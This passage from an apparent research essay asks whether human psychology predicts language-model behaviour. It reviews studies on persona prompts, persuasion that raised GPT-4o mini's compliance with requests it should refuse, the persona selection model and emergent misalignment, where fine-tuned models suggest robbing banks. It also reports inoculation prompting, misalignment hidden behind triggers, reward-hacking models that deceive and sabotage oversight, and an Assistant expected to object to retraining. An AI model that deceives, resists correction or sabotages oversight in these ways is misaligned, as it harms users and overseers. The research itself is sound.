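The conclusion also goes further than the data support. The researchers measured how similar two answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Adding a profile moved the answers about 0.21 away from those given without one. For the three most similar pairs of profiles, the answers were about 0.17 apart, so even swapping one of these profiles for its closest match changed the answers roughly four-fifths as much as adding a profile did. Whether that is a real difference depends on how much answers to an identical prompt would vary. The significance test that Harry and colleagues cite (p = 0.054) does not resolve this, because it compares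 how far each profile moved the answers from the no-profile condition. Two profiles could move the answers equally far from that condition and still produce very different answers from each other.

The same study has cleaner evidence from reward models, which score answers and provide a signal for post-training. This time the prompt described the user, and the researchers kept each answer fixed while changing only the profile of the person who had asked. One reward model, Skywork, gave lower scores with all six profiles, by between 1.02 and 1.12 standard deviations. The anxious user and the ambitious one made almost the same difference, so this model responded far more to the presence of a description than to its content. Another, ArmoRM, gave higher scores, by 0.76 standard deviations for the distressed profile and 0.31 for the driven one, and no single human analogy predicts both models'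 results.

Models tell psychological descriptions apart much better when they are asked about the description itself. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long-established test of true-or-false statements. They added a few sentences to 100 short sketches of everyday people, describing a strong, weak or opposite version of a tendency such as depression, cynicism or fearfulness. The model then judged whether each statement in the test was true of the person described.

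In large post-trained models from the Qwen-2 and Llama 3 families, the strong version moved the score in the expected direction in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, and the opposite version did so in 95 to 97 per cent. Base models were about four points less accurate. Results varied more across models on a harder measure, which also required the strong version to score above the weak one. They ranged from 0.55 for the post-trained Falcon 7B to 0.91 for the best model. Newer models have replaced all of these as well.

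The human analogy succeeds here, but the task is close to reading comprehension. One of the strong descriptions includes "I am afraid of the dark, heights, speed and many other things", which mostly settles how the person described would answer a question about fears. It is much less clear how an anxious person and an ambitious one should differ on whether to return extra change to a cashier. The two studies may therefore appear to conflict largely because their questions differ, since a description has a large effect when it contains the answer.

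### Meaning, needs and the results that do not fit

Even an incentive can work as an instruction about what to write. In an experiment from *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, answered the same mathematical questions under two prompts. One offered a reward for hedging when uncertain, and the other offered a reward for confident, concise answers. Each prompt was run 24 times at a medium reasoning setting and 24 times at a high one. At each setting, the model hedged in three or four runs with the reward for hedging and in one run with the reward for confidence. At the high setting, it got 19 answers right with the reward for hedging and 16 with the reward for confidence. At the medium setting, it got 15 right with both.

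These counts are too small to support much on their own, but they fit what one would expect from a reader with no interest in rewards. Each promise specifies the style of answer the writer wants, and mainly the style changed. The model also wrote about 550 more characters of hidden reasoning when the prompt promised a reward for caution. If that holds up in larger samples, wording can affect how much work a model does.

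So far, the evidence on answer accuracy favours predictions based on meaning over predictions based on needs. Promises of money had no measurable effect on 23 models, and courtesy had no consistent benefit. The effect of threats is less clear. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that threatening language may sometimes improve complex answers, but this is unconfirmed. Vasiliuk and colleagues tested four milder openings, from "Would you be so kind" to "You'd better answer" and "Answer the damn multiple choice question now". Answers stayed consistent on one set of common-sense questions. On another set, some models changed their answers more than others, which shows that the opening can affect answers but not whether a harsh tone makes them more or less accurate.

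Pressure can move models in other settings. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) examined how often pressure in a prompt makes three small open models fail on factual questions. Two people independently wrote six pressure messages each. On average, these messages caused fewer failures than a standard script, by 13 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29 for a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1. For the Qwen model, however, individual messages ranged from 22 points below the script to 8 points above it. The experiment used only 23 to 37 questions per model, but it suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the wording, which makes "models give in to pressure" too coarse a prediction.

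*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that classic principles of human persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent on requests it is meant to refuse. This is the hardest result to explain by meaning alone. A naive analogy with humans would have predicted an increase, and the effect is far larger than any average effect in the experiments on payment or politeness. Meaning can explain part of it, since some persuasion changes what a reader believes about a request. But other persuasion works by making refusal uncomfortable, and an overall average cannot separate the two. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

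The results may differ because the experiments measured different things. Wanting to please doesn't supply a missing fact, but whether to go along with a request can depend entirely on how someone asks. Appeals to needs may therefore have little effect on what a model gets right and a larger effect on what it agrees to do. This can't fully explain the contrast, because willing people do better on the economists' tasks. To find out, someone would have to give the same recent models a neutral prompt, an offer of payment and an informative reason, then score both their accuracy and their choices on a harmless task that leaves room for judgment, such as how many sources to check for a summary.

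## Whose psychology it is: the network or the character it writes

When a persuasive user gets GPT-4o mini to comply with a request it is meant to refuse, the user may have persuaded the network itself, or the network may have predicted that the Assistant, the character whose lines it writes, would give in. Human psychology might fit the character even if it doesn't fit the network, because the network is built quite unlike a person, while the character can be as humanlike as the text makes it.

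In February 2026, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic proposed the persona selection model, a theory based on this distinction. According to the theory, pre-training teaches a network to represent a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional people, and real and fictional AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the Assistant's traits largely explain how the finished product behaves.

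The three researchers do not claim that the idea is original. In 2022 the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that language models represent the agents behind a text, and the pseudonymous writer janus described them as simulators of many characters. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed the role-play account in 2023. On this account, a chatbot that writes "I'm sorry" is playing someone who is sorry, so we can use ordinary psychological words for the character without concluding that anything in the computer feels regret. Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, developed similar ideas about the Assistant in 2025. The newer theory gives more weight to post-training. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes the Assistant in this theory as a privileged persona, whereas earlier accounts might have treated it as one fleeting role among many.

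### Why the beliefs go to the character

A crime novelist has to know what her murderer wants, and readers can use the murderer's aims to guess the next chapter, but nobody concludes that the novelist wants to kill anyone. Anthropic attributes beliefs and aims to the Assistant in the same spirit, while calling it "fraught" to attribute them to the network. To write the Assistant's lines, the network has to represent what the Assistant believes and prefers, so an observer who works out those preferences can predict new behaviour. For example, if Claude's character prefers not to answer harmful requests, we should expect it to object to retraining that would make it answer them. (The comparison with a novelist is imperfect, because we know that a novelist has a mind of her own.)

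Some evidence suggests that preferences depend on the character. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured how Google's Gemma-3-27B ranked 500 tasks, first as its usual Assistant and then under 15 paragraph-long descriptions of other characters. The researchers selected six of these descriptions that measurably shifted the rankings. The weights were the same throughout, so we can't fully say what "the model" prefers without knowing which character is speaking.

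The theory also explains some odd remarks. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the products in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. No developer would train a model to say this, but a network that bases the Assistant's details on human shopkeepers might well write it. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter version of the theory, adds that human-like behaviour seems to be the default and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

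But some of the Assistant's traits come from stories about machines. Anthropic's researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a common goal of AI systems in stories about robot takeover. Post-training probably did not reward an interest in paperclips. Someone who predicts the Assistant's behavior from human psychology alone will miss cases like this.

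### Training as evidence about a character

The theory also predicts how training changes the Assistant. If training rewards a particular answer, Anthropic suggests asking what sort of character would give that answer and expecting the Assistant to become more like that character. This uses the same reasoning as the earlier inference from a prompt to its likely source, but infers a character instead of a situation.

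As an invented example, suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.90 to the Assistant being a careful programmer, 0.08 to a careless one and 0.02 to a malicious one. A training example then shows the Assistant answering an ordinary request with code that contains a security hole nobody asked for. To update the probabilities, we multiply each by the chance that such a programmer would write this code, then divide each product by the sum of all three, 0.076.

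| Character | Before | Chance of writing the code | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.24 |
| Careless | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.53 |
| Malicious | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.24 |

The malicious programmer is about twelve times as probable as before. Malicious people also lie and give dangerous advice, so a lesson about code has changed the expected answers to questions unrelated to code.

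Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on computer security. All three programmers would probably oblige, so we set each chance at 0.9. Every product is then 0.9 times the starting probability, and dividing by the total gives back the starting probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, so the same code now gives the network no evidence about which character wrote it.

Real training uses thousands of examples. If each counted as separate evidence, three would be enough to give the malicious programmer a probability of 59 per cent and the careful one less than a tenth of a per cent. Models trained on insecure code don't change nearly that much, and they still answer many questions normally. The calculation therefore indicates the direction of the change but is a poor guide to its size. Anthropic itself thinks the view that fine-tuning only reweights hypotheses is somewhat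 too strong for the evidence.

### From bad car advice to bank robbery

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer.

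The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked them 44 test questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

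Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. A human reader might have expected this, since absurd advice could be a joke, while plausible bad advice more strongly suggests an attempt to deceive. But some of the gap may come from the grading, because the researchers classed satirical answers as incoherent and did not count them. When they mixed good and bad data, misalignment appeared in health with a quarter of the answers wrong, but in code only with three-quarters wrong. That would make sense if the network picks up on intent, because well-meaning people often write insecure code. But Wang and colleagues attributed the weaker effect in code to how they had generated the data.

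The fine-tuned copies may have absorbed the attitude of the model that wrote the wrong answers, which was following instructions to get things wrong. To test this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for bad answers, and it still became misaligned. The original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT in its reasoning, but the retrained versions sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to "AntiGPT". Written reasoning is not a reliable record of what a network computes, but here it fits the theory well.

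### Telling a model to be evil so that it stays good

If the network learns from what an example implies about the Assistant, changing that implication should change what the network learns. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example in three sets of training data that cause emergent misalignment. After training, they removed the prompt and asked the model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. They repeated the procedure over three training runs.

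The sentence almost completely prevented the broad misalignment, though the models still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code. If training only strengthened whatever behaviour it contained, an instruction to be evil should not have made the model less evil afterwards. Anthropic compares the result to raising a child, who learns to bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in the school play.

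The meaning of the added sentence matters. Tan and colleagues found that misalignment also stayed low when the system prompt described a model whose code often has a subtle error. A nearly identical prompt, which mentioned only that users often ask for code, did not have this effect. In another test, they taught a small Qwen model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers written in capitals under the prompt "You are Bob". The model learned to use capitals but largely did not learn to answer in Spanish, much as if the prompt had explicitly told it to speak Spanish. The same method worked much less well with a character named Alice, who writes in capitals, and the researchers don't know why.

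The network may instead learn to misbehave when a certain cue is present, without changing how it represents the Assistant. Tan and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and they found that a short system prompt about the model's code could still bring out misaligned answers after inoculation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues more broadly that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. If so, inoculation shifts some of the bad behaviour to contexts the standard test doesn't cover. The comparison with the school play would then give the network too much credit, though the network would still have to respond to the meaning of the cue.

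One of Tan and colleagues' three data sets contained only harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet training on it also made the model misaligned. Most people would consider someone with these tastes eccentric. The researchers suggest that the model detects malign intent in the answers anyway, and perhaps the answers do resemble those of people who enjoy annoying strangers online. But this explains the result only after the fact. Even if training does select a character, someone who tries to predict it by imagining who wrote the training data may be wrong.

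### Characters in the activations

Researchers have also looked for characters inside the network. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a model with a system prompt that made it evil and again with one that made it kind, then subtracted one set of average activations from the other:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{a}_{\text{kind}}$$

The result, *v*, is a persona vector, a direction in which the activations move as the character becomes more evil. Adding *v* to the activations makes the model act more evil. The researchers found similar vectors for flattery and making things up. Anthropic emphasises that training data and prompts can move a model along the same vectors, which suggests that both change the character in a similar way.

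Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features, in this case 2.1 million, with only a few active at once. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen, and tested each by adding it to the activations. They then identified the ten features that most strongly influenced misalignment. The strongest was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm.

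The misalignment was also easy to undo. After 35 training steps on secure code, using fewer than 200 examples, the insecure-code model's misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. So little training seems unlikely to rebuild a set of values from nothing, but it might be enough to switch the network back to a character it already represents.

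Later work has traced the villain to its likely origin in pre-training text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models with downloadable weights and produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time by amplifying a single feature. They then searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for text that activated the features responsible, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead removed the relevant directions, and the misalignment did not re-emerge on a second pass through the training data.

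Lu and colleagues mapped the activations for many human and non-human roles and found a direction, the Assistant Axis, that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. The default Assistant lies at one extreme, close to helpful human professionals. Pushing the activations toward the other extreme makes a model stop identifying as an AI. Post-training did not create the axis, because it is also present in base models, where it seems to represent people with qualities like the Assistant's.

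A conversation can move a model along this axis. Lu and colleagues found that in emotional exchanges, activations drifted away from the Assistant's usual region, and the model behaved less like the Assistant as this happened. A user who has spent an hour describing their troubles may therefore be talking to a somewhat different character from the one they started with, though the weights are the same. Lu and colleagues also developed a way to correct the drift.

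This evidence may make the theory look stronger than it is. Anthropic warns that representations carried over from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than those created in post-training. If so, researchers will find familiar characters more readily than anything new. Some features appear only after post-training, including ones related to refusing requests and to questions about the model's emotions. One study found that they made up under 1 per cent of all features, but this count does not show how much each one matters.

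### When the character doesn't hang together

If fine-tuning selects a villain, we would expect the villain's self-description to match its conduct, or at least to differ from it in some intelligible way. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and compared the resulting models' behaviour with their self-descriptions. Of the models that gave harmful answers, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems.

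Some people are honest villains and others are hypocrites, so a defender of the theory can describe the two models that way, but would have to explain in advance which data produce which. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers another explanation, that harmful fine-tuning partly damages a network's ability to tell characters apart. When the fine-tuned models answered questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often and varied more when asked the same question again in the same role. In Qwen3-235B, differences between characters also took up fewer dimensions of the activations. The paper presents this damage as one aspect of emergent misalignment, so fine-tuning may also select a character, but some of the apparent wickedness could come from the damage.

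In *Story Imprinting* (September 2026), researchers fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant took on traits from the characters it resembled. This supports the claim that the network treats the Assistant as one more character. But the calculation with the three programmers does not explain the result, because a story about somebody else is not direct evidence of what the Assistant is like. The Assistant's resemblance to a character seems to matter too.

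### Predicting drunks without getting drunk

Some critics think the whole approach confuses predicting people with being like them. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from If Anyone Builds It, is an online supplement to a book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. It imagines an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a particular bar. She may become very good at this, but she does not become drunk. Being drunk would make her worse at it, because she might mix up the customers.

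The page concludes that a chatbot's kind or noble behaviour is a mask over something that isn't very human-like. It says people are tempted to think otherwise because of how they predict each other. A person can predict an angry friend by letting herself feel a little angry, which works because both have the same kind of brain. A network starts training with nothing in common with the people it has to predict, so it can't use this shortcut and may learn a quite different method.

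*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a 2023 blog post, similarly argues that a system can predict an output without doing the computation that produced it. A programmer can predict what a short Python program will print without running machine code in her head. Shared mistakes are also weak evidence that a model thinks like a person. If a model and a distracted person both get an answer wrong, they may simply be about equally good at the task, and there are many ways to reach a wrong answer. One commenter replied with more than a dozen studies that found similarities between language models and recordings of brain activity. The post's author answered that such studies mostly concern the brain's language-processing areas, which account for only part of human thought.

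Both arguments are hard to fault as far as they go. Predicting people well does not make a system like a person, but the persona selection model doesn't depend on that claim, because it attributes the human-like psychology to the character. Someone who wants to know what the actress will do next while she is playing a drunk should think about drunks. Knowing that she is sober is useful mainly for guessing when she might stop acting or let her own interests affect the performance. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the everyday use of psychology, but it does give reason to question the assumption that the network will always play the part faithfully.

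### Mistakes that no person would make

Models sometimes fail in ways that don't fit any human character. They have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry" and given bizarre answers to familiar riddles whose details had been changed. Some meaningless strings of text also make models behave in ways their developers trained them to avoid.

Anthropic answers with the analogy of a novelist whose character says that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may want the character to be wrong, she may not know the right figure herself, or she may be using the number for another purpose, such as sending her readers a coded message. Only the last would show that she was doing something other than writing a character. Anthropic thinks the models' strange errors are mostly like those of the novelist who doesn't know the figure, in that the network tries to write a competent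 Assistant but lacks the ability. It treats the effect of meaningless strings as a fault in the network that corrupts the character, much as getting a novelist drunk might make her characters behave oddly.

This is plausible for "strawberry", since a network receives tokens without direct access to the letters in them. But it is risky as a general defence, because no behaviour could count against the theory if human-like behaviour confirms it and inhuman behaviour is attributed to a badly written character.

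Emergent misalignment raises the same worry, because the theory's supporters mostly explained it after the event. Had the fine-tuned models stayed harmless, someone could have said that most insecure code comes from careless people, so the network had rightly inferred carelessness. This complaint is partly fair. Suppose, using the invented numbers, that malicious and careless programmers each have a 0.5 chance of writing the insecure code. However many examples the network sees, the careless programmer stays four times as probable as the malicious one, so the probability of malice can never exceed 20 per cent, which is still ten times its starting value. The theory therefore predicts an increase, as long as malicious people write such code more often than careful people do. It does not predict the size of the increase, because nobody has measured the probabilities it depends on.

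The defence about bad writing can also be tested. Errors that come from a lack of ability should become rarer as networks improve, and they should not serve any consistent purpose. If a capable model kept making an "error" that got it more computing power, a badly written character would be a poor explanation. It would also count against the theory if inoculation worked equally well with meaningless sentences, but Tan and colleagues found that it doesn't. So the theory can be tested, even if it is too loose to predict what a given set of training data will do.

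### Who flips the coin?

Views differ on how much the character leaves out about the network. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, so anyone who fully understood the Assistant would rarely be surprised by the model's behavior. At the other end, the network is like a shoggoth, a shapeless monster that AI researchers have borrowed from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. On this view, the Assistant is a mask that the creature wears for its own reasons and might one day take off.

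An intermediate possibility is that the network has a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Anthropic gives the example of a model trained to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to write a character who knows the results and lies. Or it could normally write Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. The switch would deceive the user even though neither character lied, and a psychologist who studied Alice and Bob separately would find both honest.

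In an experiment that bears on these views, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a user's message that offered it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant answering a simple question about dice, one of the model's favourite tasks in earlier tests, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply, one of its least favourite. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent.

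To rule out a mere preference for the word "heads", the researchers built 50 versions from five preferred and five disliked tasks, using each pair twice, once with heads leading to the preferred task and once with tails. The post-trained model still gave a substantially higher probability to the side that led to the task it preferred. The base model usually put the chance near 50 per cent, as it should for a coin.

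The network favoured the Assistant's wishes even though it was writing the user's words. On the shoggoth view, the network may have acquired preferences of its own. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. Or the network may have learned to tell stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants. The experiment cannot decide between these explanations, but it is evidence against treating a post-trained network as a pure predictor of text. It also makes the line between network and character less clear than the theory implies. Whichever explanation is right, the Assistant's preferences correctly predicted the output here, even outside its own lines.

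### Heavier reinforcement learning

The theory may become less accurate as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Systems that learned chess and Go from random starting weights, without any human games, came to pursue winning very effectively with no human character to draw on. A language model with enough reinforcement learning could also acquire aims that belong to no character.

Anthropic gives reasons to expect otherwise, at least for now. Pre-training has already given the network ways to represent people who pursue goals, so adapting one of these representations is easier than building something new. Developers also mostly reward behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly show. But researchers have not settled whether post-training mainly draws out existing abilities. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes,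 but Donoway and colleagues found that small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

Anthropic's researchers report an intuition that the theory did not become a weaker guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this can't settle what has happened since. They also expect that a massive increase in post-training would give networks more opportunity to develop aims outside any character. An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how hard this could be to recognise. Models that learned to cheat on real coding problems scored zero on the main test of misalignment, yet they became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. They could be described equally well as a new character who cheats discreetly or as systems that had learned what earns a reward.

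It would help to know how much a base model can reveal about the finished model's behaviour. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) studies this using models with secret instructions, such as to love owls and to spread that love through their answers. If reinforcement learning increasingly gives models aims that pre-training did not, base models should become less informative about the models trained from them.

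Enough reinforcement learning could also reshape the Assistant until it no longer resembled any character in the pre-training data. Anthropic compares post-training to evolution, which turned the same forelimb into a bat's wing and a whale's flipper. The Assistant would still have descended from a human-like persona, but asking what a person would do in its place would be of little use in predicting its behavior.

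## What persists in a model, and what psychology needs to persist

A woman who quarrels with her brother at breakfast may be short with her colleagues all morning, and anyone who knows about the quarrel can see it coming. If a user quarrels with a chatbot at breakfast and opens a new conversation at ten, the quarrel is no help in predicting the answers, unless the product has saved some record of it. So even if the Assistant stays as human-like as Anthropic expects, it may carry too little forward for much of psychology to apply. Laid out as an argument, the objection is:

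1. Much of psychology explains behaviour by states that last and that a person carries from one situation to the next.
2. A language model carries no such state from one conversation to the next.
3. So those explanations do not apply to language models.

The second premise is easier to check because engineers know what a model keeps and what it loses. The answer depends on the time span considered. The shortest span is the gap between two tokens.

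### From one token to the next

The network runs through all its layers again for every token it generates, but software normally stores some of the activations from earlier positions, and the attention layers use them at the new position. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) emphasises that a model has access to all the preceding text at once.

The stored activations contain nothing that the text and the weights do not already determine. If $h_t$ stands for the activations at position *t*, *w* for the weights and $x_1$ to $x_t$ for the tokens so far, then in a standard transformer (the type of network behind these models)

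$$h_t = F(w, x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

where *F* is the network's fixed sequence of arithmetic steps. Someone could delete the whole store, run the text through the network again and get the same numbers back, apart from tiny rounding differences. The only random step is the draw of each token, and the text records how each draw came out.

A model has internal states, even though the text and the model's weights fully determine them. A chess position also follows entirely from the list of moves, and players can use the list to set up the board again. The position is still real, and a player has to think about it to find a good move. Likewise, the activations for "Texas" in the Dallas example followed entirely from the prompt and the weights, yet replacing them changed the answer.

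The formula does rule out any state that comes from outside the text and the weights. Two copies of a model that receive the same text have the same activations, and nothing like tiredness can build up over a day's work unless the text contains signs of it. Dehaene and Naccache consider this a key difference from the brain, where loops between neurons sustain activity even without input. They add that the difference may be smaller than it looks. Successive layers can partly substitute for activity that unfolds over time, and each token goes back into the network, creating a loop that lasts while the model writes.

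### Within one answer

To write a rhyming couplet, a poet usually has the last word in mind before she reaches it. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported evidence that Claude models do something similar. To find the representations that a model can put into words, they measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, from which the network reads off its next token:

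$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations at layer *ℓ* and position *t*, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ for the final layer's activations at the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and over a thousand prompts, so it captures what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Multiplying a set of activations by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words.

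The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top word on the list was "orange" across a range of layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. None of this was visible in the output.

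In the couplet experiment, the model followed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The word "fight" was already among the candidate endings at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped its representation for that of "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the planned ending was influencing the words that led up to it.

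A model's words can therefore depend on content it has not written. But these experiments do not show a thought that keeps itself going, because the prompt named the citrus fruits and the sum, and the first line of the couplet was there to rhyme with. The network could have worked out the content again at every token. Gurnee and colleagues themselves point out that attention can retrieve earlier internal representations, which relieves the model of the need to keep them active. Human working memory, by contrast, loses its contents within seconds. (Even that contrast is disputed, since on some theories people hold items in temporary changes to the connections between neurons and reactivate them when needed.)

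Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of the brain inspired the study, suggested testing whether these representations help the model retain information over a delay. In the Anthropic team's version of the test, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of irrelevant words in between. If "violin" comes first, for example, "river" always comes last. Suppressing the representations made the model worse at the task when the gap was longer, but not when the two words were adjacent. These preliminary results suggest that the representations, like human working memory, help to hold information over a delay.

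The amount a model can hold at once may also be similar to what a person can. The researchers first counted about 25 active words, compared with the usual estimate of three or four items for people. But many of the 25 overlap in meaning, and later analyses suggest about six separate ideas.

### Thinking of a number

When someone claims to have thought of a number from 1 to 10, a friend can check the claim without ever learning the number. If the person is honest, the chance that she says yes to "Is it 7?" equals the chance that she picked 7. The same holds for the other nine numbers, so over many separate games

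$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes to } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{picked } i) = 1$$

She may have favourites. If she picks 7 in 40 per cent of games, 3 in 30 per cent and the others in the remaining 30 per cent, the sum is still 1.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran this test on 17 models. They asked the model to think of a number, inserted a fixed reply claiming that it had, and then asked about one number. They did this in 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers.

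For 11 of the models, the sum was 0.05 or less. (The figure of −0.005 for OpenAI's o1-mini must be an error, since probabilities cannot be negative.) These models answered "no" to nearly every number, although one of the ten had to be right. The sums were higher for o3-mini (0.205), Llama 3.1 70B (0.465) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.64). Only Llama 3.1 8B (0.98), the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085) and Llama 3.1 405B (1.195) had sums close to 1. According to the researchers, the low sums occur because any single guess is probably wrong, so "no" is the most plausible answer to each question taken alone.

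A sum near 1 is poor evidence that a model has picked a number, because a model that hasn't could also get that sum by saying yes one time in ten. GPT-4o's result looks like luck. When the researchers changed the range, its sum was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20.

The test shows that most of these models, all now superseded, did not commit to a number, but it does not show that their architecture prevents it. Huang and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the failures reveal a fundamental difference in architecture between these models and human cognition. A network could settle on 7 while processing the claim that it had thought of a number, and attention could retrieve that choice when the question came. Since the activations depend only on the weights and the text, the choice would be 7 in every conversation that began the same way. The model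 would then confirm 7 and deny every other number, and its sum would be 1.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who proposed the role-play account of chatbots, made a similar point with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it picks an object and then answers questions about it. Suppose a chatbot plays instead, and the user gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot may name one that fits all its answers, but if the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that also fits. The earlier answers persist in the context and rule out most objects, but the model has not settled on one of those that remain.

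Huang and colleagues played a longer version with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, asking up to 250 questions such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. On average, GPT-4o mini contradicted itself after about 41 questions and GPT-4o after about 75. GPT-4o finished only 13.5 per cent of its games without a contradiction.

GPT-4o usually contradicted itself in this game even when it had nothing to remember. When the researchers told it what the object was at every step, it finished 21 per cent of games without a contradiction. When they also supplied the correct rankings of the objects by weight, length and so on, that rose to 27.5 per cent. The researchers attribute the contradictions to the lack of a remembered object, but these results suggest that this is a small part of the problem, so the game is much weaker evidence about memory than the number test.

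### Hangman, and what happens to discarded reasoning

Written reasoning gives a model somewhere to record a choice. Huang and colleagues tested this with a mind-reading trick in which the model thinks of four numbers, then copies, reorders and removes them until one is left. If the model follows the steps correctly, that number always matches one it set aside earlier. Models that answered directly got matching numbers in 0 to 26 per cent of trials. Reasoning models did so in 36 to 100 per cent, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding in all 150. The reasoning models need not have remembered an earlier choice. No numbers appeared earlier in the conversation, so a model could choose four numbers when the final question arrived and work through the whole trick in writing.

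A choice that a model writes down lasts only as long as the text does, and standard chat software deletes the model's reasoning after each answer. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences using the game, in which a host picks a secret word and a player guesses its letters. They also offer a proof that no model can host the game properly if it sees only the public conversation.

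Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e", which fits both "lake" and "game", and the player guesses *k*. The right answer is yes if the secret is "lake" and no if it is "game". But the public conversation is the same in both cases, so the model has the same probability of saying yes in both and cannot be right every time. The proof assumes that either word could be the secret after the same conversation. A model that always arrived at "lake" from this opening could work out the word again on each turn and make no mistakes.

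In practice, the models did not do this. The researchers tested two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and two of Alibaba's Qwen3, playing 50 games with each model in each condition. After four turns they split the game into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked about five words that fitted the board, including the one revealed in the first branch. A model passed if it confirmed that word and denied the other four.

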